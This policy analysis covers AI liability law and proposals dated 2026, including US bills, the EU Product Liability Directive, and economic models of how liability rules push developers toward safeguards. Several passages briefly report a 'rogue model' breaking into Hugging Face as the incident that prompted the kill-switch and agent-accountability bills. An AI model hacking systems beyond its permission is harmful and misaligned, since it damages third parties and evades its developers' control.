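The bill has the same weakness as the 1992 Audio Home Recording Act, because it defines what it covers in terms of current technology. It covers models based on how much computing went into training them, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover them.

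In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who described giving the Commerce Secretary power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The closest old bargain is the best-efforts duty in Article 17 of the EU copyright directive. The reported terms leave open whether an injured person could rely on the duty in court, which would matter a great deal to developers.

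Another House bill resembles the requirement that digital tape recorders include a copy-limiting chip. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those models (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Developers can't do this to copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded, so the bill would have to either exempt such models or effectively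 forbid them.

### Laws that make developers easier to sue

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is the most important law in this group. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

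A company also stays responsible for defects that appear after the sale, as long as it still controls the software, including defects it could have fixed with a safety update. This is almost the reverse of the Betamax decision, in which Sony's lack of a continuing relationship with its customers counted in its favour.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or lost personal data. A family in the Raines' position could claim, but a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into could not. Developers can still argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may include some open-weight models.

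The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts against the prediction that legislatures would act late and offer protection in return. The EU adopted it in October 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, and gave developers no safe harbour. But the European Commission had proposed it two months before the launch to update a 1985 law on defective goods, so it was not a response to ChatGPT. A companion proposal written specifically for AI would have made carelessness easier to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw that proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

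California's AB 316 makes a much smaller change. It removes one defence, which prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy in the Hugging Face suit, but it does not create a new claim.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has sponsored much of the legislation in Congress on developers' liability. In 2025 he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office. That would settle the question that Judge Conway answered only in part in Megan Garcia's case. Individuals and attorneys general could sue in federal court. A business that deployed an AI system would also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* lists the American Association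 for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, among the bill's supporters.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would override certain state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections. The firm published its summary on the same day as the White House framework, so two Republican plans that differed considerably on liability were circulating at once.

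After the Hugging Face break-in, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for operators, who run the agents, and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

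The bill's test for developers seems to require only carelessness, although Hawley had earlier described the bill as covering reckless design. Carelessness is a normal basis for damages but an unusually low standard for a serious crime, so the criminal part is likely to meet more resistance. The civil part would avoid most of the dispute over knowledge in the Hugging Face suit.

Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, published on 7 October, goes further. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue, which would help people harmed by an AI system they had never used. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for catastrophic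 risks the same day. Trahan also cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently regards audits and lawsuits as complementary.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026. Under its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. SB 3444 has the same death and property thresholds, but it would give developers immunity at almost exactly the point where this bill would make them pay regardless of fault.

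The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Its bill would exempt deployers, end users and universities, and would void contracts that make them cover the developer's losses. For five years, a developer that published an open-weight model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or versions that others built from it. This contradicts the prediction that liability will follow control. The institute would justify it by saying that releasing the weights is itself the dangerous choice.

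The other template, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would apply states' existing product liability law to frontier models. Courts would consider whether people could control the model, what safety and security measures it had, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it before release. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Deployers could share liability in proportion to their contribution to the harm. The bill would change the law much less than strict liability would, because plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect.

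### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Law or proposal | Closest old bargain | Effect on developers | Backers | Status |
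|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Staple article rule | No state penalties for others' crimes | Trump administration | Recommendation only |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Conditional immunity | Immune from some catastrophe claims | Cunningham, OpenAI | Legislature passed SB 315, a different bill |
| RISE Act | Conditional immunity | Immune when professionals use the product | Lummis | Sent to Senate committee in 2025 |
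| Great American AI Act | Conditional immunity, but only from state rules | Audits, with injury claims preserved | Obernolte, Trahan | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Same | Audits, daily fines, suspension orders | Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan | Introduced July 2026 |
| Senate duty of care | Best-efforts duty | Must show reasonable precautions | Senate negotiators | In talks in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mandated technology | Must be able to shut models down | Lieu, Moran | Introduced July 2026 |
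| AI LEAD Act | None | AI systems count as products | Hawley, Durbin | Introduced 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | None | Liable for hacking without reasonable safeguards | Hawley, Murphy | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | None | Liable even if careful | Trahan | Draft |
| Model strict liability bill | None | Liable for catastrophes regardless of fault | Future of Life Institute | Template |
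| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Liable for defective software | EU | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
| California AB 316 | None | Cannot blame the AI's autonomy | California legislature | In force |

Control of Congress changes in January 2027, after the November elections. That should help Democratic proposals such as the CLAIM Act, which had little chance while Republicans held both chambers. But Trump can still veto bills, so a new federal law would probably need support from both parties, which Hawley's bills and the FRONTIER Act already have. The new Congress has about ten months to pass a general law on developers' liability early enough to count against the prediction of delay.

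### The missing levy and other gaps

None of these laws and bills would make AI developers pay into a fund for authors, as German manufacturers of tape recorders had to from 1965, but two proposals elsewhere are similar. In 2023 Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, proposed that providers of generative AI in the EU pay a levy based on their systems' literary and artistic output, which collecting societies would use to support authors. In December 2025 an Indian government committee recommended a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any lawfully accessed work and require them to pay royalties through a central body.

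The Indian plan is the closest modern version of the two-cent licence for piano rolls, because owners could not refuse permission and every developer would pay on the same terms. The plan would face Samuelson's objection about the cost of finding and paying every owner. Senftleben's levy largely avoids that cost by funding grants and social support instead of tracing each work, but an author whose books a developer had copied might get no direct payment.

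An American bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal takes the opposite approach. It would forbid companies to train on copyrighted works without permission, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. This is the reverse of the 1909 licence, and it revives the worry about the piano-roll company Aeolian, because the largest developers could buy exclusive licences that smaller rivals could not afford.

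Two other old rules have only partial counterparts. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 American statute, requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. It copies the takedown procedure of section 512, but the duty falls on the site that hosts the image, not on the developer whose model made it. The ban on tools for breaking digital locks has a parallel in a 2025 British government proposal to criminalize possessing or supplying AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. Like the lock-breaking ban, it would apply to tools built for a wrongful purpose, so it would not cover general-purpose models.

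## Which liability rule gives an AI developer the most reason to build in safeguards?

A developer has a financial reason to add a safeguard if it costs less than the liability it prevents. Developers also care about reputation, customers and doing the right thing, but leaving those out makes it easier to see what each liability rule adds.

### The economics of care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) adds spending on care to expected harm, which is the harm from an accident multiplied by its chance. Society does best when this total, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible, where x is the spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm.

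Under strict liability, an injurer pays for its own care and for any accident it causes. Its expected costs are x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it chooses the best level of care. Under negligence, a court sets the standard at that level and makes injurers pay only if they fall short of it. An injurer would meet the standard exactly, because taking less care would expose it to liability and taking more would save it nothing.

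In theory, strict liability and negligence produce the same care, but courts need to know much more to apply negligence. Under strict liability they only have to measure the harm, while under negligence they must also decide what the defendant should have done and find out what it did. Strict liability also affects how often people do something risky. A driver who pays for every accident he causes has a reason to drive less, whereas under negligence a careful driver isn't liable however much he drives.

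American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep the danger requirement but drop the uncommonness requirement, because it exempts dangerous activities merely because many people do them. The uncommonness requirement could be hard to apply in an AI case, since few companies train the most powerful models but many people use them.

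A toolmaker's position is more complicated because someone else does the harm. In *Indirect Liability for Copyright Infringement*, Landes and Lichtman (2003) criticised the Betamax ruling partly because small changes, such as altering the precision of the fast-forward button, might have protected the studios without stopping lawful recording. Both later joined Shavell and seven other scholars in filing a brief that supported the studios in *Grokster*.

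Arrow, Ayres and colleagues argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae* that suing the toolmaker is unnecessary if victims can easily find the wrongdoers, sue them cheaply and collect the money. Otherwise, it may be worthwhile if the toolmaker can prevent the wrong cheaply, as an employer can by supervising staff, or if the toolmaker influences how often the wrong happens, as a shop does when it sets the price and schedule of its deliveries. But a telephone company should not be liable for crank calls, because monitoring calls would invade privacy and interfere with lawful ones. The same objection applies to a rule requiring chatbot companies to read every conversation.

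### One safeguard under six rules

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot, and each year there is a 1% chance that a user will misuse it and cause $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. A filter costing $40,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.4% and the expected harm to $40,000. The filter would prevent $60,000 of expected harm for $40,000, so a good liability rule should lead the developer to buy it.

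The table assumes that the developer can pay and never encouraged misuse, and that every victim with a claim sues. The safe harbour protects any developer that publishes a safety report, which costs $10,000 and does not make misuse less likely.

| Rule | Does the developer buy the filter? | Developer's expected yearly cost | Victims' expected unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent only, as in *Cox* | No | $0 | $100,000 |
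| Knowledge, before any warning | No | $0 | $100,000 |
| Control, if the developer hosts the model | Yes | $80,000 | $0 |
| Negligence or design defect | Yes | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $80,000 | $0 |
| Safe harbour for a safety report | No | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Under the intent-only rule the filter costs $40,000 and saves the developer nothing. Customers might still demand it, but Anderson points out that copyright differs from physical safety here. People want a safer car, while some users of an image generator would prefer one that copies freely.

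Under a knowledge rule, the developer buys the filter only after a warning. If a victim reports a method of misuse that others are likely to repeat, ignoring the report could cost the developer $100,000 a year. This works tolerably for a film that users upload repeatedly, but it does little to prevent a single disaster that nobody warned about.

Liability based on control makes the company that hosts a model pay for misuse no matter how careful it was, which gives it a reason to install a filter. The company could also avoid liability by giving up control of the model.

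Under negligence, a developer is careless to leave out the filter, since the filter costs less than the harm it prevents. The filter would have stopped six accidents in ten, so victims could usually show that its absence more likely than not caused their harm. A developer without it would therefore expect to pay $100,000 a year. Design defect claims give a similar result, because the filter is a feasible safer design. But victims of accidents the filter cannot stop get nothing.

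Strict liability makes the developer pay even the victims it harms despite taking reasonable care, which gives it a reason to look for further precautions. Suppose that checking the training data more thoroughly would cost $15,000 and cut the chance of harm from 0.4% to 0.2%, saving $20,000 in expected damages. A strictly liable developer would do the extra checking, but a developer under a negligence rule would do it only if it expected a court to discover the omission and judge it negligent.

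Strict liability has a drawback if the chatbot earns only $60,000 a year before the costs of filtering and liability. The developer would keep $20,000 under negligence and continue offering the chatbot, but under strict liability it would lose money and withdraw it. Withdrawing the chatbot is right if it is worth only $60,000 to everyone together, but a mistake if users gain far more from it than the developer earns.

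The safe harbour has the worst result in the table because the developer spends $10,000 on the report without reducing the expected harm. The Illinois bill that would reward a published safety protocol has the same weakness. A safe harbour that listed the filter would work well until a better filter appeared, but developers would then have no legal reason to switch.

On these numbers, strict liability gives the developer the most reason to add safeguards, and negligence gives nearly as much reason to add those that a court can identify.

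### When the developer cannot pay

Now suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and its model could help someone cause $50 billion of harm. A $2 million safeguard would lower the chance of this harm by 0.01 percentage points, saving society $5 million on average. But the developer cannot lose more than its $10 billion, so it would save only $1 million on average and would skip the safeguard, even under strict liability. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof.

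A negligence rule could give developers more reason to build in safeguards, as Shavell shows, because a developer that takes enough care isn't liable. Suppose a $2 million safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.04%. If a careless developer would lose the whole company after any catastrophe, its expected loss without the safeguard would be $5 million, so it would spend the $2 million to avoid that loss.

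But victims would struggle to prove their case. This safeguard would have prevented only one catastrophe in five, so they could not show that its absence more likely than not caused the harm, and the developer might owe nothing. Some courts have dealt with uncertain causes by making defendants pay in proportion to the chance that they caused the harm. Here the developer would owe a fifth of $50 billion, or $10 billion, which would restore its reason to buy the safeguard.

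Insurance helps if insurers check for safeguards. An insurer covering the invented chatbot would charge at least $100,000 a year without the filter and at least $40,000 with it, so the developer would still gain by buying the filter. If the insurer could not tell whether the chatbot had the filter, the premium would be the same either way and the developer would have less reason to buy it.

A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe also has little reason to insure fully. If a company worth $10 billion bought $50 billion of cover, it would pay premiums to cover $40 billion of losses that it could never bear itself. Legislators could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell warns that this would further weaken the incentive to take precautions if insurers cannot observe them.

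Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). That coverage helps victims collect compensation, but a policy that doesn't price AI risk separately does little to reward a careful developer.

The nuclear industry's liability rules could be adapted to cover larger losses. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models be solely and strictly liable for certain catastrophes, up to a limit well above what they could pay from their own assets, and that they be required to carry insurance. Insurers would know the most they could lose and face fewer lawsuits, which would keep premiums affordable. But if only developers were liable, deployers would have no legal reason to stop misuse that developers cannot see.

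The law professor Gabriel Weil has a different answer to uninsurable losses. He would let juries award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases that resemble a possible catastrophe. Suppose the skipped safeguard would also reduce the yearly chance of a $10 million accident by one percentage point. Ordinary damages for that accident would add only $100,000 to the developer's expected yearly savings from the safeguard. Punitive damages of $400 million would add another $4 million, and the developer would buy the safeguard.

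Punitive damages already have a similar use. Shavell recommends them for wrongdoers who often escape detection, so that someone caught one time in four pays four times the harm. Weil would extend the idea to harms that go uncompensated because they are too large.

But $400 million is 40 times the victim's loss, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the loss are constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same constitutional problem. It adds that accidents resembling a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that developers would learn little from occasional jury awards about which precautions to take. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses.

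That paper prefers that the government act as insurer of last resort, as it already does for terrorism and nuclear accidents, and charge each developer according to its risk. A premium has an advantage over damages because the developer pays it before any harm occurs. It could therefore influence developers even over a catastrophe that would leave no court to hear the case. Setting the premium would be very hard because nobody has data on such catastrophes.

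### A duty to keep improving the product

Picker (2005), in *Rewinding Sony*, thought the staple article rule was out of date because makers could now change products after selling them. One of his examples was the TiVo video recorder, which downloaded programme listings over the telephone line. TiVo once used that connection to add copy protection to machines people had already bought. Picker noted that carmakers recall cars and that a connected product can be recalled electronically.

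Picker would treat makers differently according to whether they keep that connection.

- A maker that keeps control would have the staple article rule's protection when it launches the product. It would then have a duty to keep reducing infringement, perhaps only where this is worth the cost.
- A maker that gives up control would face a harsher test, such as liability if most use of the product infringes. It would probably also have to take sensible precautions in the original design.

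He called a product that its maker cannot reach "recklessly isolated", and was sceptical of file-sharing companies that said they had no control. An update to the FastTrack system had once cut off all of StreamCast's users, which showed that the makers of such software could still reach it after release.

The duty would suit hosted AI services well, since a developer can launch a chatbot and then fix problems that real use reveals. The harsher test would matter less for open-weight models than Picker might have hoped, because people use most general-purpose models mainly for lawful work. For open-weight models, most of the incentive to build in safeguards would have to come from his separate duty about the original design.

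Anderson goes further by considering what a company does as well as what it builds. A court would ask whether the developer had reasonable alternatives that would have reduced infringement without making the model much less useful. These could include filtering requests and outputs, removing duplicates from the training data, red-teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses) and closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The last would be difficult for services that people can use without an account.

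He also suggests that Congress could protect developers from vicarious liability in exchange for reasonable precautions, so that supervising users would no longer count against them. This would also improve on section 512's takedown system, which is of little use against a picture that only the user and the developer can see.

Anderson would even let a court count a developer's refusal to admit outside researchers as an unreasonable choice. Researchers need some protection to do this work, because testing a model may mean breaking its terms of use or making it produce something unlawful. In 2024 AI researchers signed an open letter asking developers not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. The countersuit against the studios that tested Hailuo shows why researchers might worry. Developers may fear that a tester's report will become evidence against them, so courts should probably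 give them credit for fixing what testers find.

After *Cox*, Congress would probably have to create any duty like Picker's or Anderson's in American copyright law.

### Can courts judge designs that change every few months?

Judge Ferguson doubted in 1979 that courts could manage the design of video recorders, and AI changes much faster. Anderson concedes that it may be hard to establish which safeguard was available and reasonable on a given date, especially as developers keep so much secret. A court that requires too much could make developers overspend on safeguards. If the hypothetical developer's filter cost $70,000 instead of $40,000, it would no longer be worth buying to save $60,000. But if a court wrongly required it, the developer would still buy it to avoid $100,000 of expected liability. Shavell finds that uncertainty about the standard has a similar effect, because people take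 extra care to avoid liability.

One reply is that judges can decide what was feasible for a model by looking at its developer's internal tests and rivals' products, as they do for cars and medicines. Later improvements can also help show what was feasible. American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later fix to prove carelessness, because that would discourage companies from fixing things, but the plaintiff can use it to show that a fix was feasible if the company denies it.

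Picker replies that judging a product after release is safer than approving it beforehand. In 2004 the film studios wanted the Federal Communications Commission to approve every change to TiVo's system for sharing recordings, and the agency refused to review minor changes for fear of slowing innovation. But Picker admits that courts can also overreach after a product is released. The judge in the Napster case demanded a filter that caught every song the record companies had reported, although the last tenth of an improvement often takes most of the effort. Picker would have preferred several rounds of improvement, with the record companies perhaps supplying later filters themselves.

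These replies are fairly convincing for obvious omissions, such as having no filter at all, but weaker when experts disagree about whether a technique works. Strict liability avoids this problem because a court never has to choose a design. That is a good argument for using it where the possible harm is severe and the developer can pay for it or insure against it.

### Does liability for control encourage open-weight release?

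Under a control rule, the hypothetical developer pays $80,000 a year for a filter if it hosts its chatbot and nothing if it releases the model for others to run. It will release the model if hosting brings in less than $80,000 in extra profit. A company earning $500,000 from hosting would keep hosting and buy the filter.

The pressure to give up control is therefore strongest on small developers, universities and companies that make their money elsewhere. Picker called the Napster ruling a "roadmap" for designers who wanted to avoid liability. But the file-sharing programmers who gave up control also gave away their software, whereas OpenAI and Midjourney sell access to theirs. Companies also publish model weights to attract programmers or weaken rivals, so it would be hard to show that liability caused any particular release.

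Open models also let outsiders check for bias and make it easier for new companies to compete, as Anderson points out. A rule that simply punished release would lose those benefits.

A negligence rule has a different problem with open-weight models, because users can remove the filter. If most people intent on misuse did so, the $40,000 filter might lower the chance of harm only from 1% to 0.9%. That would save $10,000 in expected harm, so no sensible court would require the filter. The main question would be whether releasing the model was reasonable at all, given what it could do and what was already available. That would let courts treat a harmless model differently from one that could help make a weapon. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, five years of strict liability would apply however reasonable the release was.

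### Promises to cover customers' copyright losses

Some developers have accepted liability that the law might not impose. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright suits over the output of its Copilot products and to pay any judgment or settlement. Google and OpenAI announced similar promises, called indemnities, that autumn.

Microsoft's promise covered customers only if they used the filters and other guardrails built into its products, and it did not cover attempts to generate infringing material. Businesses that built their own services on Microsoft's models also had to instruct the model not to infringe and test the result. OpenAI's business terms excluded customers who had disabled or ignored its filtering or safety features.

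An indemnity gives both sides a reason to use safeguards. The developer gains from a better filter because it pays when the filter fails, even if *Cox* would protect it from being sued as a contributory infringer. The customer has a reason to leave the filter on, because turning it off would end the indemnity. No legislature had to choose the safeguard, and the developer can change the indemnity's conditions as its filters improve.

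But indemnities mostly protect paying businesses from copyright claims, and the developer writes the terms. They give nothing to a family suing over a death. For other kinds of harm, the Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. A developer may find it easy to cover copyright claims, since it expects few to succeed, and much harder to cover injuries that could cost it more than the customer ever pays.
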